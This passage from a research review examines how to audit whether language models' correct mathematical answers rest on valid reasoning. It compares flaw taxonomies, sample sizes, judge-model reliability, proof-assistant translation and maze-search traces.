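Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, looked more closely at the types of flaw. They applied known-answer training to a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and collected four responses to each of 170 competition questions. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of ways flawed reasoning can reach a right answer. Four doctoral students then checked the responses against this list and could add new types. The students discarded five problems, mostly because the problem or its solution was too difficult for them.

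| Type of flaw | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | Divides by $x$ without checking that $x \neq 0$; the solution is $x = 2$ | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralization | Tests $n = 1, 2, 3$ and declares a true rule proved for all $n$ | 21 |
| Miracle step | After confused work, writes the correct value with no derivation | 21 |
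| Unverified assumption | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral; the required case happens to be | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Finds $x = -5$ instead of 5, but the question asks for $\lvert x \rvert$ | 15 |

The counts add up to 131, but Mang and colleagues report elsewhere that humans judged 152 of this model's 403 traces with correct answers to be flawed. They do not explain the difference. The share of flawed traces is 33% with the lower count and 38% with the higher. They also do not report how often the annotators agreed on a type, which matters because type labels were among the least informative in the physics pilot.

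To investigate miracle steps, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without reasoning and kept its 64 most probable answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for the other types. This suggests that the model sometimes recalls an answer and attaches it to a failed derivation. They acknowledge that the link to memorisation is only a correlation.

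### How the rule changes the rate

The three studies do not count the same things as flaws:

| | Missing justification | Error the model repairs | Error that leaves the answer unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeadon and colleagues | Not counted | Counted | Counted |
| Wang and colleagues | Counted | Not counted | Annotators may ignore minor ones |
| Mang and colleagues | Counted | Not counted | Counted |

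(Mang and colleagues' entry on repaired errors comes from their instructions to a judge model.) *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), a study of logic puzzles, is stricter about missing justification. It tells annotators to mark an error when in doubt, including when a step seems insufficiently justified. Its three evaluators agreed on about 91% of labels, so a strict rule can produce consistent labels, but the resulting error rate is still not comparable with one measured under a lenient rule.

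In an example from Wang and colleagues, a Llama model answered an AIME problem in seven steps, each with a heading. The steps announced calculations, such as deriving a formula and simplifying it, but the model carried out none of them before giving the correct answer, 245. Wang and colleagues count this as a jump in reasoning, but it would probably pass under the first-false-step rule because it asserts nothing false.

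The allowance for minor errors requires annotators to judge which errors are minor. In another of their examples, the trace estimates $\sqrt[3]{4} + \sqrt[3]{2} + 1$ as 3.318, when the value is about 3.847. The problem needs only the integer part, which is 3 either way. They list the trace as flawed, although a different annotator could reasonably have excused the error.

The published categories make it possible to estimate how much the choice of rule matters:

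| Traces with a right answer | Rule | Flawed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics (154) | As published | 24 | 16% |
| Physics (154) | Excuse exploratory and repaired errors | 16 | 10% |
| Physics (154) | Also excuse side claims and harmless slips | 2 | 1% |
| Mathematics (403) | As published, by type | 131 | 33% |
| Mathematics (403) | Excuse errors irrelevant to the outcome | 116 | 29% |
| Mathematics (403) | Excuse missing justification instead | 58 | 14% |

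The last row leaves out neglected preconditions, overgeneralizations and unverified assumptions. The figures are rough because nobody relabelled the traces, and a trace that skips a precondition may also contain a false statement. Even so, changing the rule can shift the rate by more than most training effects an audit is meant to detect.

Using the same rule for both checkpoints does not fully solve the problem, because training may change one kind of flaw and not another. When Mang and colleagues replaced the known-answer reward with one that scored the written argument, a judge model found fewer miracle steps (50 instead of 175) but more errors that were irrelevant to the outcome (118 instead of 67). An auditor who excused these irrelevant errors would see a larger improvement than one who counted them.

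A model's style can have a similar effect. Mang and colleagues gave four leading commercial models 32 questions for which their own model's correct answers, whenever checked, had rested on flawed reasoning. Annotators found flaws in 12 of 25 solutions by o4-mini and 4 of 29 by GPT-5. They noted that o4-mini wrote very little, which made its reasoning hard to assess and may have raised its flaw rate.

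A sensible audit would record missing justification, repaired errors and harmless errors in separate yes-or-no fields, so readers could calculate the rate under any of these rules. These fields may be more reliable than the error types that failed in the physics pilot, but that needs to be tested in a separate pilot.

### The cost of comparing two checkpoints

Suppose training lowers the share of flawed traces among correct-answer traces from 20% to 15%, which raises the conditional validity rate from 80% to 85%. An auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting this change and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed. With independent traces, the number needed from each checkpoint is

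$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.85 \times (0.16 + 0.1275)}{0.05^2} \approx 900$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two shares, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to the chosen risk and power. Because the difference is squared in the denominator, small effects are expensive: a fall from 20% to 18% would take about 6,000 traces per checkpoint.

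Software can discard the traces with wrong answers before anyone reads them. If accuracy is 40% before training and 60% after, the auditor has to generate about 2,250 traces from the first checkpoint and 1,500 from the second to get 900 with correct answers from each. That leaves 1,800 traces to read. If each takes 15 minutes (an assumption) and two people read every trace, the reading takes 900 hours. At the $27.50 an hour that Mang and colleagues paid, this costs about $25,000, not including the time needed to settle disagreements. A control run with known-answer training adds another 900 traces and raises the cost by half. For comparison, *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of step labels on very hard mathematics, reports over 500 hours of human work, including three rounds of review.

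Labelling mistakes further increase the number of traces an auditor needs. If annotators catch 85% of flawed traces and wrongly flag 5% of sound ones, they will measure true flaw rates of 20% and 15% as 21% and 17%. The difference shrinks from five points to four, so the auditor needs about 1,500 traces per checkpoint instead of 900.

Existing human-labelled comparisons are much smaller. Mang and colleagues' annotators found flaws in 152 of 403 correct-answer traces from the model trained on known answers and in 153 of 457 from the model whose reward scored the argument. The flaw rates differ by 4.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −2 to +11 if the traces were independent, so these labels alone do not show that either model reasoned more soundly.

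### Repeated traces and paired questions

Drawing several traces per question is an easy way to reach 900, but traces from the same question are not independent, because they share its difficulty, its tempting shortcuts and any error in its answer key. The 32 questions that Mang and colleagues gave to commercial models are an extreme example. Their own model had attempted each question 32 times, and its reasoning was flawed every time it reached the right answer. An auditor would learn almost nothing new about the overall rate from a second correct trace on such a question.

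The intraclass correlation, $\rho$, measures this overlap. It is 0 if traces on the same question are no more alike than traces on different ones, and 1 if they always receive the same label. With $m$ traces per question, the required number of traces grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$. If $\rho$ is 0.3 and the auditor reads four traces per question, the factor is 1.9, and the requirement rises from 900 traces to about 1,700. With one trace per question, the requirement stays at 900, but the auditor needs 900 questions that each checkpoint can answer correctly, which is more questions than MATH-500 contains.

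Pairing turns the similarity between traces on the same question into an advantage. The auditor takes one correct-answer trace from each checkpoint on every question and looks at how the labels change. Suppose the results are as follows:

| | Sound after training | Flawed after training |
|---|---|---|
| Sound before training | 75% | 5% |
| Flawed before training | 10% | 10% |

The share of flawed traces still falls from 20% to 15%. But 85% of the questions have the same label before and after training, so only the remaining 15% show the direction of change. The bracketed term in the formula drops from 0.2875 to $0.15 - 0.05^2 = 0.1475$, and the auditor needs about 460 questions, or 920 traces instead of 1,800. If flaws before training were unrelated to flaws afterwards, pairing would not reduce the number of traces needed.

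Giving both traces on a question to the same annotators, in random order, also helps. They have to work through the problem only once, and a strict annotator is strict with both checkpoints. However, a paired comparison covers only questions that both checkpoints answer correctly. A separate sample is needed to check whether the reasoning is sound on questions that the model first learned to answer during training.

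## How far judge models can be trusted to find step errors

Comparing two checkpoints can cost about $25,000 in human reading time, so many researchers have a judge model read the traces instead. A judge can miss flawed traces and flag sound ones. If training changes how often the judge makes either mistake, the audit will show a change in validity even if there was none.

Researchers have mostly tested judges on the outputs of finished models. None of the tests below compares a judge's accuracy on traces from before and after label-free training, so they show what kinds of error an auditor should expect but not how large those errors will be.

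### What step-error benchmarks measure

A step-error benchmark is a collection of written solutions with known errors. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems. Each item gives the problem, the solution split into steps, and the position of the first wrong step, or −1 if every step is right. One problem asks for an angle between 0° and 180° with the same cosine as 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, then claims that $\cos\theta = \cos(180^\circ-\theta)$, which has the wrong sign, so the label marks that step as the first error.

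The problems range from grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K) to olympiad mathematics (OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH), and twelve open Llama and Qwen models wrote the solutions. Annotators with doctoral-level training marked the first error in each solution, with access to the reference solution. Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if three annotators, out of at most five, gave it the same label. They discarded about 30% overall, so the remaining solutions are probably clearer than the traces an auditor will see. The annotators also counted missing justification as an error, which the first-false-step rule does not.

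The score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of two accuracies:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,a_e\,a_c}{a_e + a_c}$$

Here $a_e$ is the share of flawed solutions in which the judge locates the error at the exact step, and $a_c$ is the share of sound solutions that it passes. A judge that passes every solution has an $a_c$ of 100% but an F1 of 0. A judge with an $a_e$ of 60% and an $a_c$ of 90% has an F1 of 72.

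This score differs in two ways from what an audit needs. A judge that always placed the error one step too late would score 0, although it would count flawed traces perfectly. The score also pools two kinds of flawed solution. Of the 2,221 in ProcessBench, 1,700 have a wrong answer and only 521 are flawed correct traces. A judge that can solve the problem gets a strong clue that something is wrong only when the answer is wrong. Because each item records whether its final answer was right, an auditor can rescore a judge on the 521 flawed correct traces and the 1,179 sound traces.

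Solutions with a correct answer but flawed reasoning were much more common on hard problems. Annotators found an error in 3.5% of the solutions with correct answers on GSM8K, 19% on MATH, 32% on OlympiadBench and 52% on Omni-MATH.

When Zheng and colleagues released the benchmark in December 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini led with an average F1 of 87.9. GPT-4o scored 61.9 and Llama-3.1-8B scored 5.1. Process reward models, which are trained to score steps, did worse than the best general models, and the best existing one scored 42.1. These scores are now too old to rank frontier judges, but researchers still use the benchmark to test smaller step scorers. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), the best overall result came from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which was trained on many step labels. The benchmark's solutions average five to nine steps, far shorter than the traces many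 current models write.

Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBench*, took a different approach. They started with correct solutions from PRM800K and had GPT-4o rewrite them to contain a specified kind of error, such as a contradiction between steps or a missing condition. The benchmark has 6,216 items with a label on every step, 83,456 labels in all. Volunteers checked 10% of the items and accepted the inserted change in over 92% of them. The score is

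$$\text{PRMScore} = w_1\,F_{1,\text{neg}} + w_2\,F_1$$

where the two F1 values are the usual harmonic means of precision and recall, the first for faulty steps and the second for sound ones. Song and colleagues chose the weights to separate the models as much as possible, so the size of a gap between two judges has no direct meaning for an audit. Human volunteers scored 83.8. The best models in early 2025, o1-mini and an experimental version of Gemini 2.0, scored 68.8, and random guessing would score 50.

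Accuracy is more useful when reported separately for sound and faulty steps. ReasonEval-7B, a process reward model, accepted 95.5% of sound steps but caught only 21.2% of faulty ones. GPT-4o accepted 82.9% and caught 58.2%. A scorer that passes steps as readily as ReasonEval-7B would give almost any checkpoint a high validity rate.

PRMBench also counts redundant and circular steps as faults, even if they are true. One item asks for the product of four terms such as $1+\cos\frac{\pi}{8}$. GPT-4o inserted a detour through the formula for a sum of sines, and the labels mark steps 8 to 15 as faulty. But step 9 states the formula correctly, and the first false number appears in step 12, which evaluates the sum as about 1.41 instead of 1.31. The detour is then dropped, and the solution gives the right answer, 1/8. A judge that followed the first-false-step rule would be scored as wrong for passing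 steps 9 to 11. An auditor should therefore test judges on items whose labels follow the same rule as the audit.

### What a benchmark score can show

An auditor can use a benchmark to choose a judge. Researchers can also run it on the model they are training, before and after training, to see whether its ability to find errors changed. Neither use measures the validity of the trained model's own traces, because the benchmark's solutions are fixed and come from other models. A checkpoint's score can therefore rise while its own derivations get worse.

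Solving problems and finding errors are different skills. On ProcessBench, the mathematics-specialised Qwen2.5-Math-72B scored 45.5, well below the 61.2 of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-72B. Training can also change one skill by itself. Zheng and colleagues turned the 7-billion-parameter version of the specialised model into a step scorer by training it on human labels from PRM800K, and its score rose from 19.9 to 56.5. (Part of the gain may come from the change of format, since the original model had to write out a critique.)

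Label-free training can improve error-finding too. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, trained a step scorer without human step labels or known answers. They insert a plus sign after each supposedly correct step and a minus sign after the supposed first error, then ask how probable a language model finds these signs. If the supposed error is at step $j$, the score is

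$$S(j) = \log p_j^{-} + \sum_{t<j}\log p_t^{+}$$

where $p_t^{+}$ and $p_t^{-}$ are the probabilities of a plus and a minus after step $t$. Training rewards the scorer for choosing error positions with a high score. In the full method, the language model reads several traces in a row, with the earlier ones and their signs serving as examples. This introduced a weakness similar to the collapse that some researchers fear from voting. The score could become very high if every trace received the same error position, whether or not it was right, and Gadetsky and colleagues had to add a correction.

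The trained scorer identified first errors on ProcessBench up to 15 percentage points more accurately than its base model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, did when scoring each trace separately. The model's own probabilities therefore contain usable information about which step is false. But the scorer outputs only two numbers per step and writes no reasoning, so its gain cannot be evidence of sounder traces. The result also doesn't show that a majority-vote or confidence reward would improve error-finding. Training on pseudo-labels, which are machine-made substitutes for human labels, can also fail. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* reports a very low F1 for a scorer trained this way.

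### Judges with and without the reference answer

The physics study by Yeadon and colleagues is a better guide to recent frontier models than the old benchmark scores. Eight judges read the 237 traces and reported whether each contained an error and, if so, where the first one was. Sensitivity is the share of flawed traces that a judge flags, and specificity is the share of sound traces that it passes. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the two, so random guessing gives 0.5.

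Without the reference answer, the judges' balanced accuracy averaged 0.637. It ranged from 0.525 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, which flagged nearly everything, to 0.844 for Fable 5. On average, the judges named the exact first false step in only 26.1% of flawed traces.

The judges did worse on traces with a right answer, which are the traces that determine the conditional validity rate. Their balanced accuracy on these averaged 0.586. They caught about half of the 24 flawed traces and wrongly flagged about a third of the 130 sound ones.

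Yeadon and colleagues then gave the judges the reference answer and told them it was correct. Balanced accuracy rose to 0.796 and exact localization to 0.379. The gain in error detection was limited to traces with wrong answers. On traces with right answers, balanced accuracy went from 0.586 to just 0.597, so most of the apparent improvement came from comparing answers. A program that flagged every trace with a wrong answer, without reading any steps, would have a balanced accuracy of 0.888 on this set but would miss every flawed trace with a right answer.

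A second experiment, with seven of the judges, changed only the answer the judges were told was correct. For 82 traces with wrong answers, Yeadon and colleagues presented each trace's own answer as the correct one. With this wrong answer, the judges flagged errors 65.9 percentage points less often than when given the true answer, and 38.9 points less often than when given no answer. In 177 cases, a judge given no answer had flagged exactly the right step. It withdrew that flag in only 2 of these cases when given the true answer, but in 98 when given the wrong one.

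Conversely, giving the judge another model's wrong answer as the reference for 50 sound traces raised its flagging rate by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the new flags, the judge marked a step inside the derivation as wrong, although the reference labels showed no error there. False reference answers also affected stronger judges. Fable 5 flagged 83% of wrong-answer traces when given no answer but 19% when given a false one, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 84% to 27%.

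This matters for label-free training because its users may have no reference answers, and an auditor might give the judge the majority answer instead. After majority-vote training, most traces are likely to end in that answer. Wherever the majority is wrong, the judge would then be given a false reference that matches a false conclusion, as in the experiment.

Having the judge commit to a verdict before it sees the answer only partly solves the problem. This raised exact localization to 0.418, the highest of any condition, but revealing the answer led judges to withdraw correct flags as well as false ones. Compared with a control in which they simply reconsidered, judges withdrew an extra 41% of their flags on sound traces and an extra 19% on flawed traces with correct answers.

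Showing the judge one step at a time, with the later steps hidden, lowered average balanced accuracy to 0.614 and exact localization to 0.196. Each step gives the judge another chance to raise a false alarm, so longer traces are more likely to fail. If training lengthens traces, this procedure could make them look less sound. *GPRM* (2026) shows its scorer the later steps too, and has it check whether they use the current step reasonably and whether that step still serves the problem. Those extra checks could cause it to reject a true step that doesn't contribute to the solution.

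### Persuasive reasoning and unfamiliar writing

A judge's verdict can also depend on how a trace is written. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had judges decide whether an answer was correct, first from the answer alone and then with the reasoning behind it. In one test, Qwen3-8B answered 500 factual questions and got 23.2% right. Converted into error rates, their results for four of the judges are:

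| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, answer only | Wrong answers accepted, with reasoning | Right answers rejected, answer only | Right answers rejected, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 11% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

The reasoning led the weakest of these judges to accept most wrong answers. The two strongest in this test rejected more wrong answers but also many more right ones. Even strong judges were more likely to accept wrong answers when DeepSeek-V3.1, a more capable model, had written the reasoning.

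Overall accuracy can hide this effect. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B answered 94% of the questions correctly. When the same model acted as a judge, seeing the reasoning raised its accuracy from 75% to 95%, but it also raised the share of wrong answers it accepted from 40% to 87%. Because so few answers were wrong, the judge could accept almost all of them and still be accurate overall.

Tu and colleagues also inserted true but irrelevant statements into the reasoning, which made nearly all judges more likely to reject the answer. False statements increased the effect. The judges rated answers rather than steps, so the effects may differ in size in a step audit. But the results suggest that judges can give different verdicts to two traces with the same argument because one reads more smoothly.

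Judges also grade some writers more accurately than others. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 224 handwritten exam answers from high-school students and had four language models grade them. Each judge received the problem, the reference solution and a marking scheme. For comparison, the judges also graded 224 model-written answers to the same problems.

| Judge | Same score as the expert: students | Same score: models | Off by 2 points or more: students | Off by 2 points or more: models |
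|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 68% | 29% | 13% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 38% | 58% | 26% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 34% | 52% | 41% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26% | 37% | 49% | 43% |

Ambiguous marking rules cannot explain most of these errors, because two human graders gave the same score on 82% of a sample of 50 student answers and never differed by two points or more. In the 64 cases where Gemini 3 Pro's score for student work was off by at least two points, the most common problem was that it gave too much partial credit after a calculation error (26 cases). In another 20, it was too lenient about gaps in the logic, which is a particular concern for audits that count missing justification.

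An audit of training checkpoints deals with model-written text, which is the easier case here, but the comparison shows that a judge's accuracy on one kind of writing is a poor guide to its accuracy on another. Mao and colleagues suggest that students' steps are harder to grade partly because they are less predictable. A small language model gave the most probable token in the next step an average probability of about 0.11 for students and 0.33 for models. Confidence rewards push a model towards text to which it assigns high probability. If judges handle predictable text differently, their accuracy could shift during this kind of training, although none of these studies tested this. Imitating the surface style of the other group did not close the gap, so controlling for style alone might not be enough.

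### How judge errors distort a comparison

Let $p$ be the true share of flawed traces and $q$ the share that the judge flags. The judge flags some of the flawed traces correctly and some of the sound ones by mistake, so

$$q = \text{sensitivity}\times p + (1-\text{specificity})\times(1-p)$$

Suppose training halves the true share from 20% to 10%. With the sensitivities and specificities that Yeadon and colleagues measured without the reference answer, an audit would report the following:

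| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | Reported before | Reported after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.726 | 0.961 | 17.6% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.769 | 0.822 | 29.6% | 23.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.426 | 0.837 | 21.6% | 18.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.648 | 0.543 | 49.5% | 47.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.972 | 0.078 | 93.2% | 92.7% |

If a judge's sensitivity and specificity stay constant, the reported change equals the true change multiplied by Youden's index, $J$, which is their sum minus 1. For Grok 4.3, $J$ is 0.263, so a ten-point improvement appears as 2.6 points. Its first figure, 21.6%, looks accurate only because its errors nearly cancel. The flawed traces it misses make up 11.5% of all traces, and the sound traces it wrongly flags make up 13%.

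As with human labelling mistakes, the smaller difference takes more traces to detect. An auditor would need about 3,700 independent traces per checkpoint with Grok 4.3's labels, compared with about 200 with perfect labels, for the same 80% chance of detection. Machine labels are cheap, so the larger sample alone would be manageable.

A change in the judge's accuracy is more dangerous. Suppose the true share stays at 20%, but training makes the traces tidier, so Grok 4.3 wrongly flags fewer sound ones and its specificity rises to 0.90. The reported share then falls from 21.6% to 16.5%. This false improvement of 5 points is almost twice the change reported when training really halved the number of flawed traces. Adding more machine-labelled traces would make the auditor more confident in this false result.

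These sensitivities also cover all 107 flawed traces, 83 of which had wrong answers. An audit of the conditional validity rate uses only traces with right answers, where the judges caught fewer flaws on average. The average sensitivity and specificity on those traces give a $J$ of about 0.17, so a true ten-point fall in the rate would appear as a fall of less than two points.

### Calibrating a judge for an audit

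Like a human annotator, a judge model should label steps without seeing the reference answer, even though this will lower its reported accuracy. If the audit concerns the conditional validity rate, the judge's accuracy should be measured only on traces with right answers.

If sensitivity and specificity are known, rearranging the formula recovers the true share:

$$p = \frac{q - (1-\text{specificity})}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}$$

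This correction can make things worse if the auditor measures the judge's accuracy at only one checkpoint. In the example with tidier traces, the true share is 20% at both checkpoints. Applying the old specificity of 0.837 to the new traces gives a corrected share of 0.8%, which turns a 5-point judge error into an apparent fall of 19 points. Using the new specificity of 0.90 gives the correct share of 20%. The auditor therefore needs human labels from both checkpoints.

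Dividing by a small $J$ also magnifies sampling error. Suppose people read 200 random traces from a checkpoint and find 40 flawed, and the auditor uses their labels to estimate Grok 4.3's sensitivity and specificity. The corrected share of flawed traces would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points, however many other traces the judge checks. The human labels alone would estimate that share with a standard error of only 2.8 points.

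A safer method starts from the human estimate and uses the judge to adjust it. People read a random sample of $n$ traces from each checkpoint, and the judge reads those and many more, $N$ in total. The estimate is

$$\hat p = \bar h_n + b\,(\bar g_N - \bar g_n)$$

where $\bar h_n$ is the share that people flag in the sample, $\bar g_n$ is the share that the judge flags in the same sample, and $\bar g_N$ is the share it flags in the full set. If the judge flags more traces in the full set than in the sample, the sample probably contained too few flawed ones, and the estimate goes up. The number $b$ sets the size of the adjustment, and a regression of the human labels on the judge's labels gives the best value. A biased judge does not bias the result, because the same bias affects both terms in the bracket.

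How much human reading a judge saves depends on how closely its labels correlate with the human ones. If the true flaw rate is 20%, a judge with Fable 5's accuracy on the physics traces would roughly halve the number of traces humans must read to detect a fall to 15%, from 900 per checkpoint to about 450. A judge with Grok 4.3's accuracy would reduce the number by only about 7%, so an auditor might as well rely on the human labels alone.

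Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes. A majority vote of three independent judges, each as accurate as Grok 4.3, would raise $J$ from 0.26 to 0.32. The gain disappears if all three make the same mistakes, which is plausible because all seven judges in the false-reference experiment moved in the same direction. An auditor should report each judge's before-and-after change separately and choose at least one judge from a different model family than the audited model. Yeadon and colleagues found no consistent sign that Gemini 3.1 Pro or Fable 5 favoured traces from their own families, but their samples could only have detected a difference of roughly 20 percentage points or more, which is larger than most changes in validity an audit would look for.

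## Checking steps by computation and by intervention

The accuracy of a program that recomputes equations does not depend on how persuasively the trace is written, whereas a judge model's accuracy can. But the program can check only steps that it can convert into a computation. Intervention tests measure how much the answer depends on the steps, for example by cutting the trace short, and do not check whether the steps are true.

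The studies below cover finished models, models trained to imitate worked examples and models given known-answer training. None compares a model before and after label-free training.

### Recomputing equations and running code

The simplest checker searches a trace for equations, evaluates both sides and flags any whose sides differ. It would catch "9 ÷ 3 = 4" but miss "one-third of nine is 4" unless it could also turn words into arithmetic.

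Samineni and colleagues give an example that recomputation would miss. In a survey of 200 students, 40% like basketball, 30% like chess and 20% like both. How many like at least one?

| Step in the trace | Recomputation | Does it fit the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Basketball: 200 × 0.4 = 80 | Passes | Yes |
| Chess: 200 × 0.3 = 60 | Passes | Yes |
| Either: 80 + 60 = 140 | Passes | No, it counts 40 students twice |

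The trace treats the two groups as separate, although they overlap in the problem. The right answer is 80 + 60 − 40 = 100.

A trace that reaches the correct answer through flawed reasoning can also pass a check of its calculations. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini et al., 2026) includes such a trace from a model after known-answer training. The problem asks for the area of the region where $y \ge |x|$ and $y \le -|x|+3$. The trace describes a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), and calculates its area as ½ × 6 × 1.5 = 4.5. The region is actually a square with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5), but its area also happens to be 4.5. A naive checker would pass the area calculation but flag the line "0 = 3", which the trace correctly derives as a contradiction to show that two parallel lines never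 meet.

Running code can also check steps that are not equations. Another trace from Yu and colleagues converts 102,202,527 to binary and counts 16 ones. One line of code shows that the correct binary form has 17, and that the binary form in the trace is also wrong.

Code is less useful for checking general claims, because testing many cases does not prove a rule. *Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example that a whole number is a multiple of three exactly when its digits add up to a multiple of three. A program can test this rule on a million integers, but showing that it holds for every integer requires a proof.

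### Translating steps into a proof assistant

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if every inference follows from fixed logical rules. To check an ordinary sentence, a language model first translates the step into a formal statement. For example, "$a$ is greater than $b$ and $b$ is greater than $c$, so $a$ is greater than $c$" becomes

$$a,b,c \in \mathbb{R},\quad a>b,\quad b>c \;\;\vdash\;\; a>c$$

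where the part before $\vdash$ lists the assumptions and the part after it is the conclusion. A second model, the prover, then searches for a proof that Lean accepts. The prover can also try to prove the opposite, which would show that the translated step is false. If both searches fail, the step remains undecided.

Liu and colleagues applied this to solutions that Llama 3.1 wrote for 500 competition problems. GPT-4o produced 30,809 formal statements from the steps, and a prover allowed up to 16 attempts per statement proved 81.2% of them. Only 873 statements concerned geometry, which is hard to express in Lean, and the prover proved 72.3% of those.

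A step may go unproved because it is false, because it was translated badly, or because the prover stopped too early. If every step in a five-step trace is sound but the tools prove each with a probability of 81.2%, only 35% of such traces would pass in full, assuming independent failures. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a small network to predict whether the final answer was right from the pattern of successes and failures, rather than requiring a proof of every step. Choosing among five solutions by this score gave Llama 3.1 an accuracy of 55.1% on MATH-500, compared with 50.5% for a majority vote. The score helps pick answers, but it does not measure the share of valid traces.

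A successful proof can also mislead, because the translator may have corrected an error in the step. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) call this silent correction. They took 12,784 steps from the error-free solutions in ProcessBench and had a language model alter each one slightly to make it invalid. Three judge models rated 97.8% of the alterations effective. Eight systems then translated both versions of each step, and a prover tried to prove or refute the translations. A proof of an altered step usually meant that the translator had removed the error.

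In one example, the altered step concerned a number $x$ with $3^x = 5$. The translator Kimina declared $x$ a whole number, although it had correctly treated $x$ as a real number in the original step. No whole number satisfies the equation, so the assumptions contradicted each other and Lean would accept any conclusion from them.

All four translators trained specifically for Lean silently corrected many errors. Goedel, the best of them at translating valid steps, corrected errors more often than the other three on the three harder sets of problems. It was also the only one of the four to produce usable output on more than 90% of the steps in those sets. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, corrected fewer errors. These measurements understate the problem, since a provable translation can still differ in meaning from the original step.

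Silent correction, like a judge that misses flaws, makes both checkpoints look sounder and shrinks the difference between them. An auditor could measure silent correction by inserting known errors into traces from each checkpoint and counting how many the system catches.

Newer models translate more accurately. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, studied translations of mathematical statements rather than reasoning steps. For one translation agent, 29.5% of translations compiled in Lean but did not pass both judge models. Human reviewers confirmed that real translation errors accounted for 23.8 of those 29.5 percentage points. With GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 as translators, a review found real errors in only 4 of the 54 rejected translations. That review relied partly on Opus 5.5, so the model was assessing some of its own work.

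However, a more skilled model can still correct errors silently. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra turned an incorrect written proof into a correct Lean proof. If a model is told to produce something Lean accepts, greater skill may just make it better at repairing the argument.

Systems can also reject correct proofs. *LeanSide* (2026) compared its verdicts on 137 written proofs from its user studies with expert judgements. It rarely passed a flawed or incomplete proof, but it marked 11 of the 56 fully correct proofs as containing an error and another 4 as incomplete. Its verdicts would therefore make a checkpoint's reasoning look less sound than it is.

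### Replaying a search through a maze

Puzzles avoid the translation problem if the trace is already in a formal language. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) studied small models that solve mazes on a 30-by-30 grid, and its figures support the claims about A\* traces in *Position*.

A\* keeps an open list of cells to explore. For each cell it records $g$, the number of moves from the start, and $h$, the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal. It repeatedly closes the cell with the lowest $g+h$ and adds that cell's free neighbours to the open list, until it closes the goal. The traces list these operations. For example, "create 3 4 c2 c5" adds the cell at (3, 4), two moves from the start and an estimated five from the goal.

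A program replays the trace line by line and rejects the whole trace if any operation enters a wall, adds a cell that is not a neighbour or closes a cell that is not on the open list. It also rejects a trace if the final path differs from the one its search found. The listed errors do not include closing cells in the wrong order, so a valid trace is a legal search but not necessarily an exact run of A\*.

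Valmeekam and colleagues trained the models from scratch by supervised imitation of 500,000 examples, with no reward at this stage. Each example contained a maze, an A\* trace and a path. One model learned from mazes without loops and another from mazes with randomly placed walls. Each then solved 1,000 new mazes of its own type. The model trained on loop-free mazes found a correct path in 79.9% of them, and about 97% of the traces behind those paths were valid. The model trained on random-wall mazes found a correct path in 56.2%, and 81.1% of the traces behind those paths were valid.

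Validity fell on harder mazes. A separate model was trained on traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. On new mazes in that range, 87.9% of its correct paths had valid traces, but on mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, only 51.8% did. Length alone does not explain the fall. Longer traces have more chances for an illegal operation, but if the error rate per token had stayed the same, about 78% would have been valid.

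The researchers also trained models on swapped traces, in which each maze came with the A\* trace of a different maze. Every trace these models wrote was invalid for the maze they were given. On loop-free mazes, the swapped-trace model still found a correct path 83.3% of the time, compared with 79.9% after training on matching traces and 10.0% after training on paths alone. On random-wall mazes, it found a correct path 89.1% of the time, compared with 56.2% after training on matching traces. A model can therefore benefit from writing a trace even if the trace describes a different problem.

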